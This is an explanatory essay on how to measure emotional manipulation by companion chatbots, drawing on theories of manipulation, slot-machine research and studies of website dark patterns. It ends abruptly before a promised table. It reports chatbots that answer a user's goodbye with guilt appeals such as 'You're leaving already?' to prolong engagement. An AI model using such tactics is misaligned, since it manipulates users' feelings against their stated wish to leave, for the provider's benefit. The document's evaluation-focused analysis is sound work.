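# Measuring emotional manipulation by chatbots and companion apps: lessons from gambling, dark patterns and persuasion experiments

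## What emotional manipulation is and what measuring it involves

Emotional manipulation is influence that exploits a person's feelings to bypass or override their judgement. People have long accused relatives, salesmen and advertisers of it, and researchers now look for it in chatbots too. They focus on companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai, which offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant. Many of these apps earn money from subscriptions, advertising or in-app purchases, so users who stay longer usually bring in more revenue.

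*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) describes several tactics found in companion apps' replies to goodbyes, including guilt appeals such as "You're leaving already?" A host can say the same thing to a departing guest and make the guest feel liked. Most people would think worse of a host who charged by the hour, said it to every guest, or kept it up after a second refusal.

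Whether the app's three-word reply looks friendly or manipulative depends on facts that its wording doesn't reveal. It looks friendly if the app accepts the user's next goodbye and the user enjoys a little playful drama. It looks manipulative if it appears every time the user tries to leave, if it makes them feel guilty toward a program that, as far as anyone can tell, loses nothing when they go to bed, or if the company kept it because it makes users stay longer.

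### Neighbouring kinds of influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define persuasion as offering someone reasons they can evaluate, and coercion as narrowing someone's options until only one is rational. Both happen in the open. Deception plants a false belief, and they treat it as one form of manipulation. A companion app would be persuading a user if it reminded them that they had wanted to finish a practice interview tonight and had two questions left. It would be coercing them if it threatened to erase months of conversation unless they stayed, and really would do so. It would be deceiving them if it falsely warned that tonight's chat would not be saved.

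Rapport is a quality of a conversation (warmth, trust, mutual ease) rather than a way of changing someone's decision. It can accompany honest advice and help users get what they came for. It can also make a guilt appeal more effective, because people are more likely to feel guilty about leaving a chatbot they feel close to. Warmth by itself is therefore not evidence for or against manipulation.

Some influence is neither persuasion nor coercion, yet isn't manipulation either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised March 2026) gives the example of dressing up for a job interview. The employer learns almost nothing from the suit about what the candidate is like day to day, and nobody loses any options, but it would be odd to call dressing up manipulative. Manipulation must therefore have some further distinguishing feature, and philosophers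 disagree about what it is.

### Four accounts of manipulation

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally exploits a weakness in how the target makes decisions, and the target neither notices nor could easily find out. Similar definitions are used outside philosophy. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts often define manipulation as influencing someone toward a goal without their full awareness or understanding. An evaluator who accepted this definition would compare what users know with what the system does, checking whether users realised that a reply served to keep them in the conversation and whether the company discloses that it wants longer sessions. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) warn in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that interviews are an unreliable way to measure this, because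 people can be wrong about how a system works and because being asked the question makes them more likely to say yes.

Guilt trips are a problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, and her father, who thinks the city is dangerous, repeats all weekend that he and her mother will be sick with fear. Janice cancels, though nothing about his influence need be hidden from her. Susser and colleagues reply that overt guilting is usually a failed attempt at covert guilting, and that people can take an influence into account when they see it. Klenk objects that whether someone has manipulated you would then depend on how alert you were, and that the obvious remedy would be to train the victims. Klenk's position seems stronger for companion apps. A message like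 "You're leaving already?" openly presses the user to stay, and at most the commercial motive is hidden. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) keeps covertness as a useful proxy for manipulation but concedes that it misses guilt trips.

Another account defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be a clear example if it worked the way people imagine. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry shows how hard it is to define "bypasses reason". If it means that the target doesn't deliberate at all, the account leaves out guilt trips and nagging, because their targets still deliberate. If it covers any influence that works by something other than reasons, the account includes graphic pictures of the harm smoking does, which are not obviously manipulative even when they tell the smoker nothing new. One can answer that a well-founded fear is itself a kind of reason,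 but then we have to decide which appeals to emotion are well founded, which is close to the question the account was meant to answer.

The account does suggest a good experiment, though. An evaluator could test whether reflection changes users' behaviour by giving half of them a pause, or a reminder of why they meant to leave, and checking whether the reply still keeps them in the conversation. Alternatively, the evaluator could keep the information in the reply fixed and change only its emotional tone.

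Robert Noggle, a philosopher, proposed in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions each have a standard they can fall short of, and that manipulation is the attempt to make them fall short. A belief falls short by being false, and an emotion by not fitting the situation. This account explains the companion's reply to a goodbye fairly well. Guilt fits when one has wronged somebody, so the reply works best on users who see the companion as someone who can be wronged. Anthropomorphism, which means presenting a machine as having human feelings or needs, or perceiving it that way, is therefore very important on Noggle's account. The evaluator checks what the reply states or implies about the system against the facts, and asks users straight afterwards what they felt.

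Some defenders of this approach count a belief or feeling as faulty if the manipulator regards it as faulty, while others ask whether it is faulty in fact. A chatbot may have no view on whether guilt is warranted, in which case an evaluator can only use the second standard.

Nagging is a hard case for the view that manipulation works by inducing a mistake. A teenager who begs for a new phone every evening for a month doesn't give the parent a false belief or a misplaced emotion, only a reason to want the begging to stop. Noggle (2025) argues in *Manipulation* that this kind of pressure does induce a mistake, because the target acts against their better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that it is an open question whether pressure works this way. The parent might sensibly decide to buy the phone to have a quiet house. Still, if Noggle is right, evaluators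 can look for a gap between what users said they wanted to do and what they then did. For example, a user who says goodbye has plainly stated a wish to leave, so evaluators can check whether they keep chatting.

Klenk's own account focuses on how the influence came about rather than on the target. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something and picks a method that will bring it about, without regard for whether that method shows the person any reasons they may have for doing it. Klenk first called this carelessness and later indifference, because manipulators often take great care over everything else. The evaluator's evidence is therefore what the company rewarded in training, which version of a reply won its trials, and what measure decided the winner. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, adds a comparison that needs no access to the company's internal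 information. The evaluator works out what the system would have answered if the aim had been to show this user their reasons, and compares that with the actual answer. For example, if a user is leaving a chat and has no particular reason to stay, the answer that met this aim would simply be a goodbye.

This account classes too much as manipulation. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, discusses the philosopher Moti Gorin's hypothetical politician, who gives voters sound arguments purely because sound arguments win elections. Klenk is willing to call her manipulative. Many readers will disagree, since the voters got good reasons and could check them. The problem is worse for software. Klenk admits that every generative AI system might count as manipulative, which would make the word useless for telling one product from another.

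Some philosophers treat manipulation as a cluster of features, none strictly required, instead of giving it a single definition. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) does much the same for chatbots. Its taxonomy includes hidden aims behind stated ones, exploited vulnerabilities and tailoring to the individual, and a case need not have them all. Klenk objects that each feature on such a list brings its own false alarms and needs its own remedy. For example, a disclaimer may help against hidden influence but do nothing about a guilt trip. This is a fair objection to using a list as a definition, but a list is probably still sensible for measurement, provided that anyone who reports a number also says which feature was measured.

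### Why intent is a poor test

Between people, intent settles many doubtful cases of manipulation. Klenk's example is the sentence "you promised to give it to me!", which can be a guilt trip or a fair complaint, depending on what the speaker was trying to do.

A language model is a program that generates text from patterns it has learned from enormous amounts of writing. Companies then train it further to produce replies they prefer. Ordinarily no designer writes a line like "You're leaving already?" for when a user says goodbye. The model may be imitating the human text it learned from, which, as Carroll and colleagues point out, contains plenty of manipulation. Training may also encourage the line, because if the company rewards approval or time spent, replies that keep people talking will score well, whether or not anyone intended to make users feel guilty. The line may come from a character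 prompt, which is a set of background instructions to play, for example, a possessive boyfriend. Or the user may have asked for a clingy character and be enjoying it.

Carroll and colleagues try to define intent in a way that fits machines. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises its reward in training. It has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves some objective. The distinction is useful because a system can have an incentive and never act on it. Intent is hard to establish in a language model, though, because nobody can simply look up the model's goals or its picture of the world. One of the formal definitions they review depends on both, since it requires that the system could have acted differently and that its action was at least as good as any alternative, given its own goals and its own model of the world.

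The other approach is to draw intent from a related source. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists four: the designers, the product, the user, and the effects that someone could have foreseen. These can conflict even for a single goodbye: the designers wanted a warm tone, the product earns money by the minute, the user asked the chatbot to act jealous, and anyone could have foreseen that the reply would delay the user's departure. Klenk describes a more extreme case, in which software tests versions of a page and automatically installs whichever sells most. No person chose the winning version, but it may be a dark pattern, a design that steers users into benefiting the provider at the expense of their own welfare or choice.

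Intent still matters for blame, and philosophers such as Marcia Baron have argued that recklessness about one's methods is enough. But a measurement of intent depends on what the evaluator decides to look at. An evaluator can instead vary the possible sources of a manipulative line one at a time, for example by sending the same goodbye with the character prompt removed, from a user who never asked for jealousy. If the line keeps appearing, neither the character nor the user explains it, which suggests that it comes from the training.

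### The measuring vocabulary

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes propensity, which is how often a system uses a tactic, from efficacy, which is whether the tactic works. A system can use a tactic often without changing what anyone does. If 250 of a chatbot's 1,000 replies to a goodbye contain a guilt appeal, the propensity is 25%. If 40% of people who receive the guilt appeal send another message, compared with 25% of those who receive a plain farewell, the efficacy is 15 percentage points. Over those 1,000 goodbyes, the guilt appeals would have kept about 38 people in the conversation who would otherwise have left.

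Neither number shows harm. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so anyone who claims a loss of autonomy has to test for it separately.

The plain farewell in that example is the neutral control, the reply evaluators compare with the suspected tactic. In one experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people who had said goodbye to a chatbot and read "You're leaving already?", with a further line about just getting to know each other, stayed for another 43.1 seconds on average. People who read "Goodbye and take care" stayed for 15.9 seconds, so only the difference, about 27 seconds, can be attributed to the tactic. A curt "Bye" would have been a worse control because the comparison would have mixed the effect of guilt with the effect of ordinary friendliness, which evaluators need to keep separate.

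Whether 27 seconds is a lot depends on how much people vary. The usual effect size, Cohen's *d*, divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual results (the pooled standard deviation), here about 62 seconds:

*d* = (43.1 − 15.9) / 62 ≈ 0.44

By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Effect size is different from statistical significance, which indicates only whether chance could easily have produced the gap. With enough participants, even a trivial difference becomes significant. In this experiment, the spread within each group was larger than the group's average. Since nobody can stay for less than zero seconds, this means many people left quickly and a few stayed much longer, so few people stayed for close to the average time.

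Propensity needs somebody to decide which replies count, either human raters or a model judge, meaning a language model that labels the replies of another. Agreement between raters shows whether the definition is clear enough to apply twice with the same result. Raw percentages flatter it. Imagine two raters who read 100 replies and each flag five as manipulative, but never the same five. They agree on 90 of the 100, because both left those 90 alone, and they have not agreed on a single case of manipulation. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce, here 90.5%:

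κ = (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ −0.05

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what guessing would give, so these two raters did no better than guess.

Raters can also agree perfectly and all be wrong. A score is valid if it measures what it is named after, and no formula can establish that. One check is whether different tests of the same supposed trait give similar results. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) ran six leading models through 13,590 scenarios in six settings, from negotiation to office-style work by AI agents, and ranked the models in each setting by how often they manipulated. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. With only six models, the correlation between any two rankings is noisy, but an average this close to zero is hard to reconcile with the tests all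 measuring a general tendency to manipulate. A model's good score in a negotiation game is therefore very weak evidence of how it will behave when a lonely user tries to say goodnight.

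## Slot machines: how exploitative design was measured and regulated

Slot machines are easier to measure than chatbots because every spin has a price, the manufacturer fixes the odds in advance, and anyone with the design documents can calculate how often a loss triggers lights and music. This has let researchers test individual features of the machines, and some regulators have since banned such features. Gambling researchers call them structural characteristics, meaning anything built into a product that affects how people gamble, from the speed of play to the sound of a payout.

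### How a multi-line machine works

On an old three-reel machine, the player bets on one line across the middle and can easily see whether it has paid. Modern video slots let players bet on many lines at once. Lucky Larry's Lobstermania, for example, shows three symbols on each of five reels. Players can bet on up to 15 lines, three of them straight rows and the rest zigzags, and a line pays when at least three matching symbols run along it from the left.

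Suppose a player on a similar machine bets 5 cents on each of 20 lines, so the spin costs $1. One line pays 20 cents and the other 19 pay nothing. The spin is a loss disguised as a win, because the player loses 80 cents while the matching symbols flash, a coloured line joins them and the credits chime as they count up.

In *Losses disguised as wins in modern multi-line video slot machines* (2010), Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues calculated how often this happens. They obtained the design documents for Lobstermania through a freedom of information request and examined all 259,440,000 possible outcomes. The table below shows some of their results, and the last column is calculated from them. "Real wins" include spins that exactly return the stake.

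| Lines played | Real wins | Disguised losses | Plain losses | Share of celebrated spins that lose money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | 0.0% | 94.9% | 0% |
| 5 | 11.9% | 6.0% | 82.1% | 34% |
| 10 | 13.3% | 13.8% | 72.9% | 51% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 18.4% | 67.4% | 56% |

Someone playing one line hears the winning sounds about once in 20 spins, and always at least breaks even on those spins. Someone playing all 15 lines hears them about once in three spins, but loses money on more than half of those spins. Sharman, Aitken and Clark (2015) point out in *Dual effects of ‘losses disguised as wins’ and near-misses* that spreading small bets over every line produces the most of these disguised losses without changing the share of stakes that the machine pays back on average.

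Slot machines pay out on a random-ratio schedule, in which chance settles each result and the number of spins between wins varies around an average. This is loosely called a variable-ratio schedule, but that term strictly means a schedule that works through a list prepared in advance (Pisklak, Yong and Spetch, 2019, *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*). Under either schedule, a player learns very little from a losing run. If a machine pays on one spin in five, about 11% of ten-spin stretches contain no win (0.8 to the power of 10), and the spin after a losing run is as likely to pay as any other.

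A near-miss is a losing result that looks close to a win, such as two red sevens on the line and a third just above it. Some near-misses happen by chance, but others result from how the manufacturer sets up the game. Outsiders learned this from PAR sheets (probability accounting reports), which lay out a game's mathematics. In a 2009 analysis of these sheets, Harrigan and Dixon found that near-misses occurred far more often than chance would produce (described in Barton, Yazdani and colleagues, 2017, *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses*).

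The usual method is a virtual reel, a hidden list of stopping positions from which the computer picks one when the player presses the button. Some positions appear on the list more often than others. Suppose the position that puts a seven on the line appears once, while the positions that leave it just above or just below the line appear six times each. Players will then see the seven beside the line 12 times for every time it lands on it. *Psychophysiological arousal signatures of near-misses in slot machine play* (Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues, 2011) reports that Ontario's technical standards allowed exactly that ratio for single-line games, and describes it as 12 times the chance rate. But an evenly weighted reel would show the seven beside the line twice for every time it lands on it, so the true multiple seems to be nearer six.

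A slot machine player who sees two sevens and almost a third was never close to winning. According to Pisklak and colleagues, the random number generator runs through about 4.3 billion values at roughly 1,000 a second, and pressing the button selects the current value. A basketball player can learn something about how to throw the next shot from one that hits the rim, but a slot machine player can't learn anything similar from a near-miss.

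### Changing the sound of a loss

Dixon and colleagues tested whether players react to a disguised loss as a loss or as a win. They recruited 46 students who hadn't played a casino slot machine in the past year. The students played a real Lobstermania machine with $200 of the researchers' money, betting the maximum of $3.75 a spin for two 15-minute sessions. Electrodes on two fingers recorded skin conductance, a standard measure of arousal that rises when people sweat slightly.

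Among the 40 students with usable recordings, the average response was similar after wins and disguised losses, and significantly smaller after plain losses. The effect was modest, with the type of outcome explaining about 8% of the variation in the analysis. A study of 40 people could also have missed a difference between wins and disguised losses. In contrast, heart rate, which the researchers also measured, slowed noticeably after real wins but was similar after disguised and plain losses.

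The experiment also did not show what had caused the reaction. A disguised loss comes with sounds and flashing symbols, but it also returns some money, and either might excite people. To test the effect of sound, Dixon, Collins and colleagues (2015), in *Using Sound to Unmask Losses Disguised as Wins in Multiline Slot Machines*, assigned 157 people to one of three versions of a simulated machine and had them play 300 spins. Disguised losses came with winning sounds in the standard version and with silence in the second. In the third, disguised losses and plain losses both triggered a negative sound.

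Afterwards the participants classified 20 results as wins or losses and estimated how many of their 300 spins had paid more than they cost. With the standard sounds, most people classified disguised losses as wins, and they significantly overestimated how often they had won. With the negative sound, most people classified disguised losses correctly, and their estimates were close to the truth.

This is a very good way to test a design feature. The machine still took the player's money and paid some of it back, so the researchers could compare what people believed with what had happened, and see the belief change with the sound. The silent version best isolates the effect of removing the celebration, because a negative sound also tells players that they have lost.

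The physiological results are much less convincing. In 2010, skin conductance after disguised losses resembled that after wins, while heart rate resembled that after plain losses. In 2015, the pattern was reversed. An evaluator who records both measures and decides afterwards which to believe can find support for almost any conclusion. The players' estimates are better evidence because anyone can check them against the record of spins, and Barton and colleagues found the same overestimate in five studies.

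Neither experiment shows that disguised losses keep people gambling, because participants could not choose how long they played. The closest thing to behavioural evidence is a study, cited by Sharman and colleagues, in which 94% of regular gamblers preferred a multi-line game to an equivalent single-line game. They may have been misled about how much they were winning, or just liked getting small payouts more often.

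### Do near-misses keep people playing?

The psychologist B. F. Skinner suggested in 1953 that almost hitting the jackpot makes people more likely to play again, at no cost to the machine's owner. Psychologists have since offered two main explanations. Players may mistake a near-miss for something like a win, or find it so frustrating that they spin again to get rid of the feeling.

In 2011, Dixon and colleagues tried to determine whether players mistake near-misses for wins or are frustrated by them. Near-misses should be at most as arousing as wins in the first case, but could be more arousing in the second. The 65 participants, who ranged from novices to problem gamblers, each played 240 spins on a simulator, including 24 in which two red sevens landed on the line and a third stopped just off it. The average skin conductance response was 0.87 microsiemens after these near-misses, 0.09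 after wins and 0.08 after plain losses. The researchers found no significant difference between problem gamblers and novices.

The ninefold gap came from a lopsided comparison. Apart from one jackpot halfway through, the wins paid 5, 15 or 25 credits, while the near-misses showed players a 2,500-credit prize they had apparently just missed. The researchers acknowledge that larger wins might have produced responses closer to those for near-misses. Most other studies have found near-misses more arousing than ordinary losses but no more arousing than wins, according to Hultman, Vadlin and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomic responses during Gambling*. Their own experiment, with 270 young Swedes, also found larger skin responses to near-misses than to other losses. However, because of an equipment failure, they had no skin data for 69 participants, including everyone with a high score for gambling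 problems.

Sharman and colleagues had 40 people, mostly students, play a simulated slot machine, half of them with disguised losses and half without. At 24 points in the game, players rated from 0 to 100 how happy they were with the result and how much they wanted to go on. The wish to go on averaged 45 after an ordinary miss, 49 when the last matching symbol stopped just short of the line, and 37 when it passed through the line and stopped just beyond it. A simple average of the two kinds of near-miss is 43, so a study that combined them might have concluded that near-misses discourage people from continuing.

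The experiment is also one of the few to combine near-misses with disguised losses. People enjoyed spins more when they came with a disguised loss, and disguised losses widened the gap in happiness between the two kinds of near-miss. But the group with disguised losses did not report a significantly stronger wish to continue than the other players. Its overall happiness ratings were higher, but the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.065).

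To measure persistence rather than just the desire to continue, researchers usually let people play for a while, secretly stop the machine from paying, and count how many more times they play. In the best-known study, from 2001, Kassinove and Schare gave three groups near-misses on 15%, 30% or 45% of spins. After the wins stopped, the groups played an average of 5.9, 10.3 and 6.7 more times, respectively. The idea that near-misses prolong play most at about 30% comes largely from this result, and *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette* still presents that idea as something research has shown.

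Pisklak and colleagues don't think the study is strong enough to support this conclusion. The spread within each group was larger than the group's average, so a few very persistent players could have produced the peak at 30%. The near-misses also stopped when the wins did, so it is unclear why they would have kept anyone playing. Another much-cited experiment, by Côté and colleagues in 2003, found that people who saw near-misses played 33% longer than people who didn't. But in its first phase a near-miss came before every win, and a player who saw one had a 75% chance of winning on the next spin. This gave them a good reason to carry on after a near-miss, which players on a real machine don't have.

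The reviews disagree about what this evidence shows. Barton and colleagues, who covered 51 studies of near-misses and disguised losses, conclude that near-misses motivate continued play and that Queensland's ban on deliberately designed near-misses is justified. Yet they found only three studies in which near-misses lengthened a session, and three others in which near-misses had no effect on how many times people gambled. Pisklak and colleagues criticise two of the three positive studies. On bet size, one study found an increase, one a decrease and one no change. Barton and colleagues' conclusion therefore seems too strong if it means that people play for longer, though the evidence that near-misses are arousing and make people *want* to continue is considerably better.

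Pisklak and colleagues also ran their own experiments. In one, 178 students played at least 300 rounds of a simple game that cost 5 cents a round and paid out on about one round in five. The wins then stopped, and half the students got near-misses in their place while the other half got "far misses", in which only the second and third symbols matched. The two groups did not differ significantly in how long they kept playing. Two similar experiments with pigeons, which used food as the prize, also found no significant difference.

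These null results are weak evidence too. The students' data were only about 2.4 times as likely if near-misses had no effect as if they had one. In a final experiment, even a signal that pigeons had clearly learned to associate with food did not make them persist once the food had stopped. The standard test may be bad at detecting this kind of influence, in which case neither the positive nor the negative results mean much.

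### Britain's rules and what they changed

Great Britain's Gambling Commission acted before researchers had settled these arguments. Online games there had no speed limit until 2021, when the Commission announced a minimum of 2.5 seconds per spin for online slots. It also announced bans on autoplay, features that speed up play, and losses disguised as wins.

Under the Gambling Commission's current *Remote gambling and software technical standards (RTS)*, a game must not celebrate a return that is less than or equal to the total stake. It may display the amount, briefly show the winning lines and play a short sound to mark the result, but it may not use the sights and sounds associated with a win. An inspector can check this with only the stake, the payout and a screen recording, without having to prove that the designer meant to mislead or that a particular player was misled.

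Another of these rules forbids products from actively encouraging customers to continue gambling after they have indicated they want to stop. One example in the guidance is offering a free game to someone who has chosen to exit. This test is also objective, because it covers any feature that "could reasonably be expected to encourage" the behaviour.

The rules have since become stricter. The Gambling Commission's *Updates to RTS effective 17 January 2025* include a minimum of 5 seconds per game for online casino games other than slots and poker between players. The ban on celebrating losses now also covers all online casino games. The UK government's *A maximum stake limit for online slots games in Great Britain* sets a maximum of £5 a spin, or £2 for people aged 18 to 24. The law firm Wiggin gives the starting dates as 9 April and 21 May 2025 respectively. At one spin every 2.5 seconds,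 a 30-year-old can still stake up to £7,200 an hour, though most of that would normally come back as winnings.

The Gambling Commission's *Assessment of online games design changes* (June 2023) found that people played slots less intensively after the 2021 rules took effect. Wiggin reports that the share of sessions lasting more than an hour fell from 7.8% to 6.9%. Players didn't raise their stakes to make up for the slower spins, and the Commission found no evidence that leisure gamblers enjoyed the games less. But players' ability to stick to their intended playing time did not change significantly. The Commission couldn't say whether the rules had reduced problem gambling, in part because the Health Survey for England had changed its method between 2018 and 2021.

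A more basic weakness of the assessment is that the rules took effect together and applied to every licensed operator. Nobody can tell which rules made the difference, and there was no similar group of British players on unchanged slots for comparison. The rules also didn't stop the business from growing. Operators' revenue from online casino games, after paying out winnings, rose from £3.2 billion in 2019/20 to £5 billion in 2024/25, according to the UK government's *Proposed changes to Gambling Commission fees*.

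New machines in physical venues will soon face similar rules. Evans (2026), in *Personal limits and real-time staff alerts to be mandatory*, reports that before they start, players will have to accept default limits of 20 minutes and £150 in losses or set their own, up to 60 minutes and £450. The rules take effect in stages between March 2027 and October 2028. Tupikova (2026), in *Gambling Commission Sets Limits for New Gaming Machines From June 2027*, adds that new Category B machines must show players how much they have won or lost overall, and that existing machines are exempt. The exemption leaves many players without the new protections, but it would let researchers compare old and new machines operating side by side, although they would have to account for the fact that players who dislike limits can choose the old ones.

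### Finding the people who come to harm

The most common way to identify people with gambling problems is to ask them. The Problem Gambling Severity Index has nine questions about the past 12 months, such as whether the person has bet more than they could afford to lose. Each answer scores from 0 ("never") to 3 ("almost always"), so the maximum total is 27. A score of 8 or more indicates problem gambling, 3 to 7 moderate risk, and 1 or 2 low risk.

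The index is quick and allows comparisons between studies, but it is an imprecise way to judge a product. It covers all of a person's gambling over a year, so it can't show which game caused the harm or whether last month's redesign helped. It also relies on people being honest with themselves. And a score of 8 can come from answering "sometimes" to eight questions or from severe trouble on just three.

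Online operators have another source of evidence in their records of every deposit, stake and withdrawal. Possible warning signs include long sessions, rapidly rising deposits and cancelled withdrawals, although British operators are no longer allowed to let customers cancel a withdrawal, so that sign is no longer available there. The UK government's *Online Slots Stake Limit Impact Assessment* lists unaffordable spending and binge gambling as indicators of harm, but describes them only as "associative". Betting records alone also don't show whether a customer can afford to lose £500. *Gambling Commission confirms introduction of financial risk assessments* (Dawson, 2026) reports that the regulator has decided to phase in financial checks on high-spending online gamblers.

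Averages are particularly misleading here because a few players can account for most of the losses. Chambers' *Gambling Commission announces measures to make online casino games safer by design* gives the average loss of British slots players as £67 a month. In a hypothetical group of 100 players, if 95 lost £20 each and the other five lost £960 each, the average would also be £67, but the five would supply 72% of the revenue. Actual spending on gambling machines is also concentrated. Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government, estimated in 2010 that problem gamblers accounted for about 40% of this spending, with a plausible range of 22% to 60%. The range is wide partly because the estimate depends on what people report in surveys about their own losses.

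Regulators sometimes act on this sort of evidence alone. *Could the provision of multiple game themes be a neglected gambling product* (Newall, Hayes and colleagues, 2025) notes that £10 scratchcards were withdrawn from the British market in 2019 because people experiencing harm bought a disproportionate share of them. A feature can seriously harm a few customers even when its effect on the average customer is tiny.

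Experiments are poorly suited to detecting how slot machine design affects the heaviest gamblers. Newall and colleagues tested whether letting people switch between four visual themes made them play a simulated slot machine for longer, and found no evidence that it did among 990 participants. To protect people at risk, however, they excluded anyone who scored above 7 on the Problem Gambling Severity Index, so the result doesn't apply to the heaviest gamblers. Excluding them was ethically right, and most experimenters in the field face the same problem.

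Newall and colleagues also discuss a study of more than 40,000 online casino customers, in which eight structural characteristics together explained only 7.7% of the variation in how many bets people made. This result is a reason not to blame everything on design, but it doesn't show that design has little effect. If nearly all the games are fast, speed can't explain much of the difference between players, even if it makes all of them bet more.

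Other tools score the game instead of the player. AsTERiG, developed by researchers in the German-speaking countries, and GamGard, used by some lotteries, assign points for features such as how often people can bet and how quickly they learn the result. A regulator can apply them before a game goes on sale, when there are no players to survey. But someone has to decide how many points each feature should get, and for near-misses, at least, the evidence on behaviour offers very little guidance.

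### What carries over to chatbots

An evaluator can compare what a chatbot appears to do with what it actually does, much as Dixon and colleagues did with slot machines. If a companion app shows a user the message "I've been waiting for you all day", the evaluator can check whether the program did anything between messages, then ask users what they thought was happening. Where a companion app contains a slot or card-draw game, the gambling measures apply directly.

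Evaluators can also remove one feature at a time, randomly assigning users to the suspect line or a neutral control. The near-miss research suggests some precautions. Users should be free to leave at any time, since an experiment with a fixed length can't show whether a feature makes people stay. Variants that look alike may need separate analysis, because two kinds of guilt appeal could have opposite effects, as the two kinds of near-miss did. Evaluators should also count what users do rather than infer it from a raised pulse.

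Evaluators need to report results for the heaviest users separately, which for a chatbot usually means using the company's own records. Heavy use isn't the same as harm, so they also need to ask those users about their lives. Researchers have begun to develop scales of chatbot dependence for this purpose.

The same calculation can't be done for a chatbot. Dixon and colleagues could go through every possible outcome of Lobstermania, but nobody can list every reply a chatbot might give. An evaluator can only sample replies, and may have to start again when the company updates the model. A disguised loss is a loss by definition because the payout is smaller than the stake, but a chatbot's reply has no payout or stake to compare. If a reply prolongs a conversation by ten minutes, it may have deprived the user of some sleep or helped them through a bad evening.

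This makes some gambling rules a poor model for chatbots. A compulsory pause between messages, like the 2.5 seconds between spins, would slow a useful conversation as much as an exploitative one. The rule against urging customers to continue after they have indicated that they want to stop looks much more promising. Nobody has to judge the conversation's value to apply it, because the user has already decided to stop.

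## Deceptive websites: counting dark patterns and proving their effect

Until April 2023, people who wanted to cancel Amazon Prime had to get through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, although joining took one or two clicks, according to a US government complaint that Quartz describes. Making it harder to cancel than to join is a typical dark pattern. Researchers have counted dark patterns on thousands of websites and run experiments to test whether they work, and regulators have obtained internal documents that show what companies knew about them.

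### From tricks to effects on users

Harry Brignull, a British designer, coined the term "dark patterns" in 2010 and set up a website to collect examples. He described them as tricks that "make you do things that you didn't mean to" and named 12 types. One of them, confirmshaming, means making people feel guilty for saying no, for example with a button that reads "No thanks, I hate saving money". It is the closest thing on a shopping site to a companion app's guilt appeal, but it involves little trickery because customers can see exactly what the shop is doing.

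In 2018, Colin Gray and colleagues built a new taxonomy of dark patterns from examples people had posted on Twitter, with five groups: nagging, obstruction, sneaking, interface interference and forced action. Their definition required deception, which doesn't fit all five groups. A daily pop-up offering to turn on notifications, for example, is annoying but not deceptive.

Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer (2021), in *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?*, compared 19 definitions and found many such mismatches. Eleven referred to the designer's role, and only nine mentioned any benefit to the company or harm to the user. Gray, Santos and colleagues later suggested that the lack of an agreed definition has probably limited the research's influence.

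Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer classified dark patterns by what they change for the user, using six attributes. Four concern the user's choices. An asymmetric design makes one option take more effort or embarrassment than another, as in confirmshaming, where only one of the two buttons is worded to shame the user. A restrictive design removes an option, as when members can join online but cancel only by phone. A covert design hides how it steers people. Disparate treatment puts some users at a disadvantage, as when a game lets richer players pay to skip a challenge. The other two attributes concern information. A deceptive design creates a false belief, and an information-hiding design delays or obscures something the user needs to know, such as a handling fee that appears on the last page.

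These attributes describe a design but don't explain what is wrong with it. Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer offer four perspectives for explaining that: the welfare of the individual user, the welfare of society, the aims of existing law, and the user's autonomy. From the first perspective, a dark pattern changes people's choices or information to benefit the designer at the user's expense. They don't say that intent is irrelevant, but the measurements they propose concern what happens to users, so an evaluator can carry them out without knowing what the designer intended.

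How researchers measure a dark pattern's effect depends on the harm. For financial harm, they can compare how much people spend on the suspect page and on a neutral one. For privacy, they can check how many people end up with the settings they wanted. They can also measure wasted time and attention, or ask people whether they noticed they had another option. Harm to society is harder to measure because it includes customers' loss of trust in honest shops and weaker competition between companies.

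Most of these comparisons need a neutral control. The simplest is the same page without the suspect feature. Researchers can also use a competitor's page, though this is risky if the whole industry uses the same trick. Alternatively, they can base the control on what the law requires or what users reasonably expect.

### Counting dark patterns on 11,000 shopping sites

Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019), in *Dark Patterns at Scale*, began with a list of 361,102 popular websites. They used commercial software to pick out the shopping sites and kept the 19,455 in English. A crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically, then searched these sites for product pages by looking for an "Add to cart" button or something similar. It found 53,180 product pages on 11,286 sites.

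A second crawler chose a size or colour, put the product in the cart and went to the checkout, saving the text at each step without buying anything. This produced about 13 million pieces of text. The researchers removed duplicates, including text that differed only in its numbers, which left about 1.3 million. Software then grouped these into 10,277 clusters of similar wording, such as messages beginning "No thanks", so that a person could look through them quickly and decide which were dark patterns.

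One researcher reviewed the clusters and kept 1,768 that might contain dark patterns. Two researchers then labelled a sample of 200 of these, and their agreement was well above chance (kappa = 0.74). They settled their disagreements with the rest of the team, and one researcher labelled the rest of the 1,768. The first pass is the weak point, because the paper reports no second check of the 8,509 clusters discarded there.

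The team found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 sites, or 11.1% of those it examined. The table below gives the total for each category.

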